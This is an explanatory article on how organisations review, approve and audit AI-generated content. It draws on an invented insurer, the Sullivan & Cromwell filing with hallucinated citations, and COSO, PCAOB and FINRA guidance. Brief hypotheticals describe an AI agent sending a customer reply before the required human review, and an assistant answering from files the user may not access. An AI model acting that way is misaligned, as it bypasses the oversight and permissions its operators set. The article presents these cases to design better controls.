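# Oversight and approval controls for AI-generated content in organisations

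## What review and approval of AI-generated content involve

Review and approval are the steps in which an organisation examines a piece of content and decides whether to release it under its own name. Newspapers, law firms and insurers had such steps long before generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or computer code from written instructions. For example, a sub-editor would read a reporter's copy, and a partner would sign a junior lawyer's brief. Many organisations now apply the same steps to AI-generated material, from court filings to pictures in advertisements. They have to decide who reviews what, who can block a release, what records to keep and how quickly content can go out.

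### One notice, from request to correction

Take an invented insurer that sells home insurance. It wants to tell its policyholders about a new way to claim for water damage, and it uses an AI system to write the letter. (The figures in the example are illustrative.)

A manager in the claims department starts with a *request*, which sets out what the letter is for, who will get it and which documents it has to agree with, in this case the policy wording. People easily leave out the documents, and then the reviewer has nothing to compare the letter with.

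An employee gives the request to the AI system and has a page of clean prose within seconds. Every version is a *draft* until somebody approves it. In this draft, customers have 30 days to report a leak, but under the policy they have 60. This is a *content error*, meaning something wrong in the item itself, such as a false statement, an invented source or a misleading image.

*Review* means examining an item's substance to find what is wrong with it. A claims specialist compares the letter with the policy wording and corrects "30 days" to "60 days". A colleague who checked only tone and spelling would have missed the error.

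*Approval* is the decision that a particular version may go out, made by someone with authority to refuse. At the insurer, the head of customer communications makes this decision. Someone who signs but cannot refuse is only being informed. Approval covers only that version, so if a colleague later runs the text through the AI system again to make it friendlier, the insurer has a new letter that nobody has approved and that may contain the 30 again.

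*Release* is the moment the item reaches its audience or takes effect, whether a person or software sends it. The insurer's mailing system releases items overnight.

*Correction* covers what the insurer does afterwards to repair an error and its effects. If the wrong deadline had gone out, the insurer could easily send a second letter, but it would also have to find the customers who reported a leak on day 45 and were refused. Other customers might have checked the letter on day 45, decided they were too late and never contacted the insurer, so they would not appear in its claims records.

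Throughout, the insurer keeps an *audit trail*, a record from which someone uninvolved can reconstruct how staff made, checked, approved and released the item. This record can reveal a *governance failure*, a fault in how the insurer authorised, recorded or released the item, whether or not the content is right. For example, if the mailing system sent an accurate letter on Tuesday but the head of communications approved it on Thursday, the insurer has had a governance failure even though no customer has lost anything.

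### Who reviews, who approves and who answers for it

*Editorial responsibility* is the ultimate legal responsibility for publishing an item, and either a person or an organisation can hold it. In a one-person newsletter, the same person reviews the text, approves it and is legally responsible for it. At an insurer, for example, a claims specialist may review the text and the head of communications may approve it, while the company holds editorial responsibility.

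Dividing the work this way adds a second reviewer, but each reviewer can misunderstand what the other is checking. The specialist fixes whatever looks odd and trusts the head of communications to read the letter properly, while the head of communications sees the specialist's initials and assumes the facts are settled. The two have different questions to answer, so the head of communications may be right to refuse a letter even if the specialist finds nothing wrong with it, because the new claims process isn't ready or because the same customers got a confusing letter last week.

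These distinctions now have legal weight in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* quotes an exception for text that has gone through human review or editorial control and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July, describes the required review as substantive and not cursory. The insurer's letter to its own policyholders would probably fall outside the rule because it does not inform the public at large, but a public safety warning about faulty boilers on the insurer's website might well be covered.

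### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A *control* is any step that prevents, detects or corrects a content error or a governance failure. Auditors sort controls by when they act.

A preventive control acts before a fault exists. For example, the insurer could build a letter template that takes the reporting deadline straight from the policy database, so neither the employee nor the AI system writes the number. A detective control finds an existing fault, as when the claims specialist compares the letter with the policy. A corrective control repairs the fault and its effects, for example by sending the second letter and searching for refused claims.

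Whether a check counts as preventive or detective depends a little on point of view. The specialist who catches the 30 detects an error in the draft and prevents it from reaching the customer, so two auditors could reasonably classify the same check differently. It is more useful to ask what remains if the control fails. If the template fails, the specialist may still notice the error. If the specialist misses it too, the next chance to detect it is a customer complaint.

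Controls on software that acts without a person at each step can also be sorted into preventive and detective. Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI* describes advice from COSO, a body funded by five accounting, finance and auditing associations, that builds on the 2013 edition of its general framework for internal control. Where AI routes tasks through a workflow, COSO recommends that staff simulate and test any change in the routing before it goes live, which is a preventive control. It also recommends that they write down the routing they expect so that they can spot departures from it, which is a detective control.

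### What AI changes

All of these steps predate AI, and an insurer in 1990 could also have sent out the wrong deadline. But AI changes the conditions under which the steps have to work.

Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports, from a Gallup survey in the second quarter of 2026, that writing is among the most common uses of AI at work, along with research and problem-solving. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, though most report no change in mental effort. These self-reports don't measure checking directly, but they give no indication that people are using the time saved on writing to scrutinise the results more closely. An employee who once wrote a single letter can now produce a version for every group of customers in a morning, so drafts may pile up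 faster than anyone can read them.

An AI system states a wrong deadline as fluently as a right one, which removes a clue that reviewers use to find errors. People who are guessing tend to write vaguely or get the name of a regulation wrong, and experienced reviewers slow down at such places. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), written as guidance for COSO, warns that outputs can be "confidently wrong" and advises organisations to treat them as claims that still need validation. It adds that automation can multiply errors as readily as good work. One wrong number in the insurer's prompt could appear in every letter that staff produce from it.

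The reviewer of an AI-generated draft may be the first person to think about its content, whereas someone who writes a draft themselves has to think about it before handing it in. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of American AI chatbot users, in which 51% said that they felt lazy or felt they were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% said that they were growing too dependent on the chatbot for answers instead of thinking for themselves. The questions covered both private and professional use, so the figures for office work could be higher or lower.

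The Wharton researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for the habit of leaving judgement and responsibility to AI output. According to the Reuters Institute, their three experimental studies with 1,372 participants found that people adopted answers the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and still became more confident. This weakens an assurance that reviewers have long relied on. When the employee at the insurer says "I've been through it and it's fine", they may be sincere without having really checked the content.

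*AI agents* are systems that can take actions, such as sending or publishing what they draft. With an ordinary drafting tool, somebody has to copy the text into an email and press send, which gives them a chance to stop, although nobody designed that step as a control. An agent that answers the insurer's customers can read a message, compose a reply and send it within seconds, so review and approval happen only if someone has built in a pause for them. Agents are spreading mostly in big companies. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year before. In smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Those figures include agents that manage stock or write software,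 so the share of organisations whose agents send out content must be lower.

### How common AI use and checking are

In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, the company's running set of indicators. A separate survey gives a figure that fits. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 45% of American workers use AI for work at least once a month, which falls between Gallup's weekly and yearly shares. (They count self-employed and gig workers, whom Gallup leaves out.)

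Gallup puts daily AI use at 44% in technology, 29% in finance and between 8% and 17% in most other industries. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all hours saved. If drafts follow a similar pattern, most of an organisation's AI-generated content comes from a small number of heavy users, and it would help whoever plans the reviews to know who they are.

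Organisations are adopting AI faster than they are telling employees how to use it. In the Gallup figures, 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, while 26% say it has communicated a clear plan for doing so. Even if all of those 26% work where AI has been integrated, they make up only about half of the employees in such organisations.

There is much less evidence on checking. The best-known figure comes from McKinsey's 2025 report *The state of AI*. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees review all of its output before use, for instance before a customer sees a chatbot's reply. About as many said employees check 20% or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees review everything.

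McKinsey's figure comes from answers collected in July 2024 from 1,491 participants in 101 countries, so it is more than two years old and dates from when far fewer organisations used agents. Participants were estimating what their colleagues do, and may have counted a quick skim as a review. A low share of reviewed output is not necessarily bad. UWCISA (2026), a blog on information assurance, summarises the COSO guidance as allowing anything from redoing the work in full where the risk is high to checking a sample where it is low. But the survey doesn't show whether an organisation that checks a fifth of its output chooses the fifth that most needs checking or an arbitrary one.

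McKinsey has not repeated the question. The nearest item in the survey that Tinkoff and colleagues ran in May and June 2026 is whether an organisation has determined how and when a human needs to validate outputs. The companies that profit most from AI were more likely to have done so, but that group has only 92 respondents, and an organisation that has a rule about checking may not follow it. So nobody has a good current estimate of how much AI-generated content a person reviews before it goes out.

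### How newsrooms differ

Practice can differ widely even among news organisations, whose business is publishing. In 2026, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, and found three broad approaches.

Some newsrooms have no formal review process. Their journalists started using tools like ChatGPT on their own, and the newsrooms never introduced a policy or oversight, often because they lacked the time or money. If the invented insurer worked this way, a conscientious colleague might still read the water-damage letter carefully, but no one could say afterwards whose job it had been.

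Other newsrooms start with written guidelines, supported by committees from several departments, and put a person in charge of checking AI-generated content. The insurer in the example takes roughly this approach.

A few larger organisations, including the Finnish broadcaster YLE, the BBC and Czech Television, have staff dedicated to responsible AI. Czech Television appointed its first such officer, the intellectual-property lawyer Veronika Macurova Krizova, in January 2026. At the BBC, James Fletcher's team handles risk, principles and evaluation, while a separate Editorial Policy unit remains responsible for the editorial principles. Fletcher does not want his team to approve everything. Thousands of BBC employees already make editorial decisions alone every day and go to a central team when they need help, and he would like AI governance to work the same way. A central team can also run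 detective controls across many items to find problems that reviewers of single items would miss. Fletcher gives the example of a translation system that favours male pronouns, which would be evident from 10,000 texts but not from one.

In almost every newsroom Sharma studied, the main safeguard for AI-generated content was still a person reading it, and the work was visibly straining staff. Scroll, a news site in India, has had to limit how much AI-assisted work it expects its staff to review. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how many newsrooms follow each approach, and Sharma did not count the errors that got through under any of them.

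## Telling a content error from a governance failure

A newsroom or an insurer that counts the errors it lets through still has to work out what kind each one was. Suppose a customer complains that an insurer's letter gave the wrong deadline for reporting a leak. The fault may lie in the text, in the way the letter was sent, or in both, and the complaint alone doesn't show which. Staff who guess may fix only the problem they noticed first. They might correct the deadline but leave the mailing system able to send the next letter without approval, or they might add another signature to a process in which nobody compares the text with the policy.

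### Sorting an incident

An investigation starts with the exact version that went out, because a later draft may already contain the correction. Someone who did not work on the item then judges its content and the process behind it separately.

The investigator judges the content by comparing the item with the material it had to match, such as the policy wording, the court decision it quotes or the data behind a chart. They judge the process by comparing what staff did with what the organisation's rules required for that kind of item: who had to review and approve it, what they had to record, and in what order. Judging the content before looking up who approved it is safer, because knowing that a senior person approved it can make a doubtful sentence seem correct.

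This gives four possible results, shown here with examples from the insurer.

| | Staff followed the process | Staff did not follow the process |
|---|---|---|
| Content right | The water-damage letter gives the correct 60 days. The claims specialist reviews it, the head of customer communications approves that version, and then the mailing system sends it. | A notice gives customers the correct new phone number for claims, but nobody approved it. |
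| Content wrong | An analyst reviews a report on water-damage claims and the finance director approves it, but the report counts some claims twice. | An AI agent wrongly tells a customer that the policy covers a flooded cellar, and sends the reply before the claims specialist has read it, as the rules require. |

The correct notice that nobody approved is easy to miss because no customer will complain about it. Auditors have a rule for such cases in PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for examining a company's controls over its financial reporting. The severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect an error, and on how large that error could be, whether or not one has occurred. Auditors must also test the control itself rather than conclude that it works because they found no errors in the accounts.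 By the same reasoning, a year of accurate notices would not prove that the insurer's approval step works, because the employees who write the notices may just have been careful.

The analyst and the finance director followed the procedure for the approved report, but they had no check for duplicate claims. Reminding everyone to follow the procedure would not add that check, nor would requiring a second signature.

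The reply about the cellar has both faults, and the insurer may well fix only one. If it only corrects the agent's rule on cellars, the agent will still send its next reply without anyone checking it. Making the agent wait for the specialist, without correcting the rule, would leave the specialist to catch every wrong draft about cellars.

If nobody at the insurer ever decided who approves a change of phone number, the employee who sent the notice broke no rule. Sending the notice was still a governance failure, because nobody with the authority to refuse it agreed to its release. The insurer has to write an approval rule before it can blame employees for not following one.

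### Three governance failures

*Unclear approval* means that nobody can identify a person who had the authority to refuse this version and agreed to release it. The question to ask is "Who could have stopped this version, and did that person agree to it?" Answers like "it went round the team" or "legal saw it" are a bad sign, because several people may have read the notice, each assuming that someone else was deciding.

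Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology executive writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), expects most organisations that fail at labelling AI-generated content to fail because legal, communications, security and product teams pass the decision back and forth. Afterwards, no one can say who owned it, what evidence they reviewed or who approved an exception. Bouzoukas argues from experience in large organisations and gives no figures. He proposes a one-page table that shows the board who owns each decision, what proof that decision needs and who can pause publication until the proof exists.

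An organisation has a *missing audit trail* when an outsider could not show from its records alone what staff checked, what they compared it with and who approved the result. This can happen even when staff did everything else right. If the claims specialist compared the letter with the policy but wrote nothing down, the insurer cannot later tell that letter apart from one that nobody checked.

*Release before review* means that an item reaches its audience before staff have finished the review or approval that the rules require. Timestamps usually show whether the last required check ended before the first reader could see the item, as they would for the letter that the insurer sent on Tuesday and approved on Thursday.

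Timestamps help less when a review happens on time but in a rush. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief in a Delaware federal court that cited legal authorities an AI system had made up. The local counsel said the brief had arrived at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. A log might show that the local counsel had the brief before it went to the court, but not whether there was enough time to read it.

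If the records are missing, the investigator may be unable to answer the questions about approval and timing. In that case it is better to report a missing audit trail than to infer from the letter's accuracy that somebody approved it.

### A correct answer to the wrong person

ISACA, an international association for people who audit and manage information technology, makes a similar distinction with an example about pay. A manager asks the company's AI assistant about compensation ranges. The answer may be accurate, but it comes from executive personnel files that the manager has no permission to see. ISACA classes a hallucinated (made-up) answer as a performance problem, and a sensitive answer delivered to the wrong person as a legal, compliance and governance failure.

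Fact-checking would not help here, because the answer matches the files. The company has to enforce access rights in the software, so that the assistant cannot open those files on the manager's behalf. ISACA warns against relying on written instructions to the assistant, such as "Don't reveal confidential information", and points out that no audit committee would accept such a safeguard in finance. It also wants companies to keep an audit trail that links every answer to an authenticated request, the data the system was allowed to use and the controls in force at the time.

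ISACA goes further, arguing that confident wrong answers are not the real risk. It offers no evidence for that ranking, and a wrong answer about insurance cover can do a customer more harm than a leaked salary range would do. The distinction is also more useful for classifying individual faults than whole incidents. If the assistant had opened the forbidden files and then misreported the figures, the same answer would have involved both a performance problem and a governance failure.

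### Two tests for overlapping faults

When an incident may involve both a content error and a governance failure, the investigator can separate them by imagining that one thing had gone right and everything else had stayed the same.

A governance failure is one that would still need repair if the content had been right. Suppose the letter that the insurer sent before its approval had also contained the wrong deadline. Even with the right deadline, the insurer would still have a governance failure, because its mailing system doesn't wait for approval.

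*Would the error still have gone out if staff had followed the process?* If not, the process is workable, and the insurer needs to find out why people or software didn't follow it. If the error would have gone out anyway, as with the double-counted claims, following the process more closely won't help, and the insurer needs a better check or a way to prevent the error.

Under the PCAOB standard, a control has a deficiency in design if it would miss its objective even when it operates as designed. It has a deficiency in operation if it is well designed but doesn't operate as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. If an approver can't refuse content, the control has a deficiency in operation, even if the approver reads every word.

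The test about the process requires a guess about something that did not happen, and whoever designed the process will be tempted to guess in its favour. The insurer could replace some of the guesswork by giving the faulty letter to a claims specialist who has never seen it and asking for the normal review. If the specialist misses the wrong deadline, the process can clearly let such an error through. If the specialist finds it, the insurer has learned less, because people who suspect they are being tested read more carefully than usual.

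The answer can differ between errors in the same document, so the investigator should ask the question about each error separately. This matters a good deal in the best-documented case of 2026.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy court in Manhattan on behalf of the provisional liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, part of a Cambodian conglomerate. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the judge for inaccurate citations and other errors in the motion, including AI hallucinations. His letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), is public, along with a schedule of corrections.

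An opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. The firm, which represents objecting debtors in the case, said that words the motion quoted "do not appear in chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code". City AM's *Elite law firm apologises for AI ‘hallucinations’ in bankruptcy case*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the firm also pointed to several decisions that the motion had misquoted or misidentified. Dietderich learned of the problem a week after the filing.

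Accounts of the number of errors differ. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* repeats a New York Times count of around three dozen, while Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* puts the number of corrections at roughly 40. The schedule has 42 entries, each for one paragraph or footnote, and several correct more than one mistake. Of these, 21 concern the motion and 21 concern five other filings in the case. The firm re-read those five filings afterwards and found no AI-related errors in them. Some of the mistakes in the motion also appear to have come wholly or partly from manual error, and the firm did not mark which ones. So nobody outside the firm can say how many errors AI caused, only that they all fall within the motion's 21 entries.

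Many of the corrections to the motion only change a page number. One fixes the volume, page and year cited for a decision. Others replace words that the motion had presented as quotations from earlier cases. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* notes that some corrections replace or remove authorities that an AI tool appears to have invented. The firm also deleted a passage quoting section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as permitting relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without the other side present. The motion asked for that kind of relief, so the quotation mattered to its argument.

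The errors in the other five filings were mostly smaller. They included wrong paragraph references and wrong titles for reports by the United Nations and Amnesty International. In one declaration, the firm named the wrong legal provision as the source of a possible 14-day delay.

The firm already had many of the safeguards a consultant might recommend. Lawyers could use generative AI only after completing two training modules, which taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the firm tracked who had completed them. The office manual required lawyers to independently check everything they received from an AI program, including case citations. The court has a similar rule requiring filers to "review and verify any computer-generated content", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

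Dietderich told the judge that the firm had not followed its AI policies when preparing the motion. The firm also had policies and training for reviewing legal citations, whether or not AI was involved. The citation review missed both the AI-generated citations and the manual errors.

The motion therefore involved a content error, a breach of policy and a failed check. If the AI system had happened to produce accurate citations, the firm that filed the motion would still have needed to address the breach and fix its weak citation review. But Boies Schiller would have had much less to complain about, and the filing firm might never have discovered either problem.

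The process test gives different results for different errors. If the lawyers had followed the office manual, the false quotations would probably not have gone out, because anyone who looked up the cited decision would have seen that the words were not in it. But the manual's rule on AI output does not cover a page number that a lawyer mistypes. The general citation review was supposed to catch that error and missed it, so following the AI policy more strictly would not have kept it out of the motion.

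Dietderich did not explain why the citation review failed. If the reviewers were told to check only the form of each citation, they could have followed their instructions perfectly and still missed an invented quotation, which would be a deficiency in design. If they were told to open every case but skipped some because the motion was urgent, the deficiency would be in operation. Dietderich took responsibility for the failure but did not identify who had used AI, which policy they had broken or who had approved the filing. The AI program also remains unnamed, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the firm also lacked clear approval or an audit trail.

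The firm filed a corrected motion on the day of the apology. That fixed the content, though Above the Law argues that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks in their effort to trace money for victims of online scams. The breach and the failed check were harder to fix. The firm told the judge that it had fully reviewed the circumstances and was still considering whether to strengthen its training and review processes.

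### Is the distinction artificial?

A sceptic might say that nearly every content error that matters is also a governance failure, because a weak process is usually what lets bad content reach an audience.

Research on accidents gives this objection some support. *Tackling medication errors*, a paper on patient safety, describes the Swiss cheese model, in which an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese, with holes that errors pass through. Accidents happen when active failures by individuals combine with latent conditions in the system around them. Time pressure, distraction and overconfidence are common precursors. On this view, the lawyer who left an invented citation in an emergency motion is only part of the explanation for the error.

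The law sometimes links the two as well. In its response to a court's order to show cause in another bankruptcy case, the law firm GRSM (2025) quotes a federal rule that normally makes a firm jointly responsible for a violation by one of its lawyers. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), however, describes a case in which the judge sanctioned a lawyer for failing to verify a brief with AI-generated errors but chose not to penalise the firm. Both cases concern who is responsible for an error, but a firm that accepts joint responsibility still has to work out what to change.

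The objection is right about causes. The false quotations in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion reached the judge only because the checks on them had failed. But one repair may not fix both the error and the failed checks. Correcting the motion did not address the lawyers' failure to follow the AI policy, and training the lawyers would not have corrected the motion. At the insurer, the template that fills in the deadline would prevent the wrong number, but the mailing system could still send the letter without approval. A lock on the mailing system would stop that, but the head of communications could still approve a letter with the wrong number.

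Sometimes the repairs belong to different organisations. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that Boies Schiller had also apologised earlier in 2026, over a filing in a proposed class action against Amazon. A lawyer at another firm, Just Food Law, had used generative AI, and Boies Schiller had failed to catch the resulting error. Boies Schiller needed a better check on outside work, because a rule about its own AI use would not have stopped the other firm's lawyer from using it.

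The objection also doesn't cover the notice that was correct but that nobody approved. An insurer that investigated only content errors would never look at that notice, because it contained none.

*Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach*, a commentary on the European Commission's Futurium website, challenges the distinction. Sullivan & Cromwell had a policy, training and a review process, but the errors still got through. The author concludes that the real fault arises inside the AI model before it produces any text, where no policy can reach it. The commentary promotes the author's own technical method for intervening at that point.

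Better models would help because they would invent fewer citations for people to catch. But the author counts all 42 entries as AI-generated errors, although half of them concern other filings in which the firm found no AI errors. A model that never invented anything would not have changed that half, and the lawyers would still have been ignoring the firm's policy.

The distinction is hardest to draw when staff follow a process that was unlikely to work. Suppose the insurer gives a reviewer ten minutes to check a long report against hundreds of claims. The reviewer uses all ten minutes, the right person approves the report, and the records are complete, but the report is wrong. By the definitions used here, this is a content error and a failed check, because nothing went wrong with the approval, the record or the release. One could reasonably argue that setting the ten-minute limit was itself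 a governance failure. Under either name, the test about the process leads to the same repair, which is to give the reviewer more time or less material to check. Whether to make that repair before others depends on how often such errors occur and how much harm they do.

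## Sorting content by consequence and assigning controls

Few organisations have time to check everything they produce with the same care. The invented insurer makes 1,000 items a week with AI, from meeting notes to letters to its regulator, and its reviewers could not read them all as closely as a court filing. So the insurer sorts its content into *risk tiers*. Items in the same tier get the same controls because errors in them have similar consequences.

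Hardly anyone objects in principle to matching controls to the consequences of the content. The Advertising Association's voluntary UK guide, *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026), recommends that advertisers review outputs in proportion to risk. The hard part is deciding which category each piece of content belongs in, and keeping it there when people are in a hurry.

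### Listing what goes out

The insurer first lists its *content streams*, which are recurring types of content that share a purpose, an audience and a delivery route. Replies to questions about claims are one stream and advertisements are another. For each stream, the insurer notes roughly how many items it produces a week, who receives them, which documents they must agree with, and which person or system releases them.

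The insurer does better to start from the places where content leaves the company, such as the mailing system, the website, the chat window and the portal for regulatory filings, and then ask each team how it makes what it sends there. The IT department probably has a list of approved AI tools, but that list leaves out the employee who drafts a reply in a private chatbot account and pastes it into the company's email. Starting from the mailing system covers that reply, because it still goes out through the company's mail server.

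Some content never passes through any of those places. A salesperson may text a customer from their own phone, and a summary in a claim file stays inside the company even though somebody acts on it. The insurer will only hear about such items if staff can mention them without getting into trouble. A team that sends three times as many messages as last year with the same number of people is also worth a visit. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's advice to US brokerage firms, recommends training staff and giving them approved AI tools to reduce unsupervised use. This seems likely to help, since someone with a decent approved tool has less reason to use a private one, but it won't eliminate unsupervised use.

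Outside suppliers belong on the list too. Boies Schiller's trouble in the Amazon case began with a lawyer at another firm, and an insurer's advertising agency could similarly pass on an invented statistic.

### Five questions for placing a stream

*Who relies on the item, and what will they do because of it?* Counting readers is easier than finding out what they do, but it can be a misleading measure of an item's consequence. A two-line summary read by a single claims handler may lead to a refused claim, while a million people may see an advertisement and ignore it.

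*How bad would an error be?* The insurer should consider a bad error that could plausibly happen rather than the typical one, which is a misspelt name. The harm also depends on the number of recipients, since a wrong deadline harms one customer in a single reply but could harm thousands in a mailing.

*Can the insurer undo the release?* It can correct a web page in minutes, but people may already have acted on the old version. Finding the customers who checked the water-damage letter on day 45 and gave up would be much harder.

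*Can software check the claims?* A program can compare a deadline or a premium with the policy database. Judging whether "comprehensive cover" in an advertisement will mislead people is harder. Review takes less work when software can check a claim, but a missed error does just as much damage. The answer should therefore affect which checks the insurer uses, not the content's tier.

*Does software release the item?* If it does, nobody checks the item just before it goes out, and the same mistake can reach many customers before anyone notices. The insurer can make the software wait for a person's approval, or limit what it can do alone. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the second approach in new guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA suggests giving AI agents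 narrow access to systems, keeping them out of trading, payments and account changes, logging their activity in detail and making clear who can shut them down. The insurer's agent might answer questions about opening hours by itself but need a person's approval for any reply about what a policy covers.

Organisations often turn such answers into scores and average them, which can hide a serious risk. Suppose the insurer scores the number of readers, the harm from an error and the difficulty of undoing it, each from 1 to 4. A court filing might get 1, 4 and 3, and a blog article 4, 2 and 2. Both average 2.67, although an error in the filing could lose a case. It is safer to classify a stream by the most serious error that could plausibly get through.

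### Why "was AI used?" is not enough

Whether AI helped make an item is a poor guide to its consequences, although many organisations start with that simpler question. An AI-written invitation to the office lunch can do hardly any harm, while an employee who mistypes a deadline can cause a customer to lose a claim. Sullivan & Cromwell's rule on checking AI output, for instance, did not cover the manual errors in its bankruptcy motion.

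The question is also getting harder to answer. An employee may write a letter, ask an AI system to shorten it and then rewrite half of the result. If answering "yes" means waiting two days for a reviewer, some people will answer "no" and the insurer will lose information it needs.

The consequences of an error should decide the tier, but the insurer should still record AI use and add checks for it within a tier where needed. A reviewer who knows that AI drafted a report is more likely to open every citation, because AI systems invent sources more often than people do. If a faulty prompt produced one wrong letter, the insurer will want to find the other letters from that prompt. Some laws, including the EU's labelling rules, also depend on whether AI generated the content.

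### The insurer's four tiers

The insurer ends up with four tiers. All the figures are illustrative.

| Tier | Content | Items a week | Review time per item | Review time a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal notes | 600 | 2 minutes | 20 hours |
| 2 | Customer messages | 300 | 6 minutes | 30 hours |
| 3 | Public articles and marketing claims | 90 | 20 minutes | 30 hours |
| 4 | Regulated or legal documents | 10 | 120 minutes | 20 hours |
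| All | | 1,000 | | 100 hours |

The ten documents in tier 4 are 1% of the items but take a fifth of the time, as much as all 600 internal notes together.

| Tier | Review before release | Approval and release | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee who will use the note reads it for obvious mistakes. | The same employee decides. | The software saves the version automatically. |
| 2 | A claims specialist compares the message with the policy and the customer's file. Software checks dates and amounts. | The specialist can refuse the message, and an AI agent has to wait for the decision. | The version sent, the specialist's name and the time. |
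| 3 | A specialist in the subject checks each factual claim against its source. | The head of customer communications approves the version. | As for tier 2, with the sources and the approver's name. |
| 4 | A lawyer or compliance specialist opens every source and checks every figure and quotation. | A named senior officer approves the final form, and nobody changes it afterwards. | As for tier 3, with every correction and the reason for it. |

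Most streams are easy to place, but two gave the insurer trouble.

The insurer puts the water-damage letter in tier 3, with public articles, rather than in tier 2 with other customer messages. The letter goes to every policyholder at once, and the insurer could not trace everyone who gave up a claim because of a wrong deadline. The higher tier adds 14 minutes of review for a letter that thousands of people will rely on. The letter also describes rights under a contract, which could justify tier 4. The insurer decided against tier 4 because the letter makes only a few statements, and a specialist can compare all of them with the policy wording in 20 minutes.

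The second case is an AI-written summary of a customer's claim file. Only employees see it, but a claims handler who reads it instead of the file may refuse a valid claim because the summary left out a plumber's report. The insurer puts these summaries in tier 2 with the customer messages. Such cases are probably common. FINRA's *GenAI*, a page of guidance for brokerage firms, lists summarising documents and extracting information from them as its members' top use of generative AI. An organisation that files every summary under "internal" could give its lightest review to material that employees use to make decisions about customers.

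### When a regulator has already chosen the control

In some industries, a rule fixes the control for certain content, and a firm's own tiers can only add to it. For example, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* (Rule 2210) sorts the written material a brokerage firm sends to investors, mainly by audience. Material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a registered principal, meaning a supervisor with the right registration for the product, must approve it before use. Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors count as correspondence, which the firm reviews under its own written procedures. Material for institutional investors alone also gets more flexible treatment. Some retail communications do not need advance approval, including posts in interactive online forums and material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes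 the firm's products.

In its FAQ on the rule, FINRA has told firms since May 2024 that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI generates them. FINRA also says a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what kind of investors receive them and how many. This complicates planning, because a firm may not know in advance how many customers will get much the same answer. More firms now face this problem. According to Almazora, a quarter of FINRA's members have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

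In July 2026, FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement of approval in advance. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which kinds of retail communication a principal has to approve before use. The proposal lists eight factors to consider:

- how complex the product is and how well the firm knows it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the material
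- whether it recommends an investment or promotes a product
- whether the product comes from an affiliate or another company
- whether the material seems tailored to a particular audience or person
- whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and the way the firm distributes it
- any history of problems with similar communications

The use of AI is not on the list, although FINRA gives the speed and volume of AI-generated material as one reason why the present rule is hard to apply. A firm that stopped reviewing everything in advance would have to train its staff, document the training and monitor whether people follow the procedures. It could also go on approving everything. FINRA took comments until 11 September 2026, and the existing rule applies unless a change takes effect. (A different amendment to Rule 2210 already has approval from the US Securities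 and Exchange Commission. As Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, explains, it concerns projections of investment returns.)

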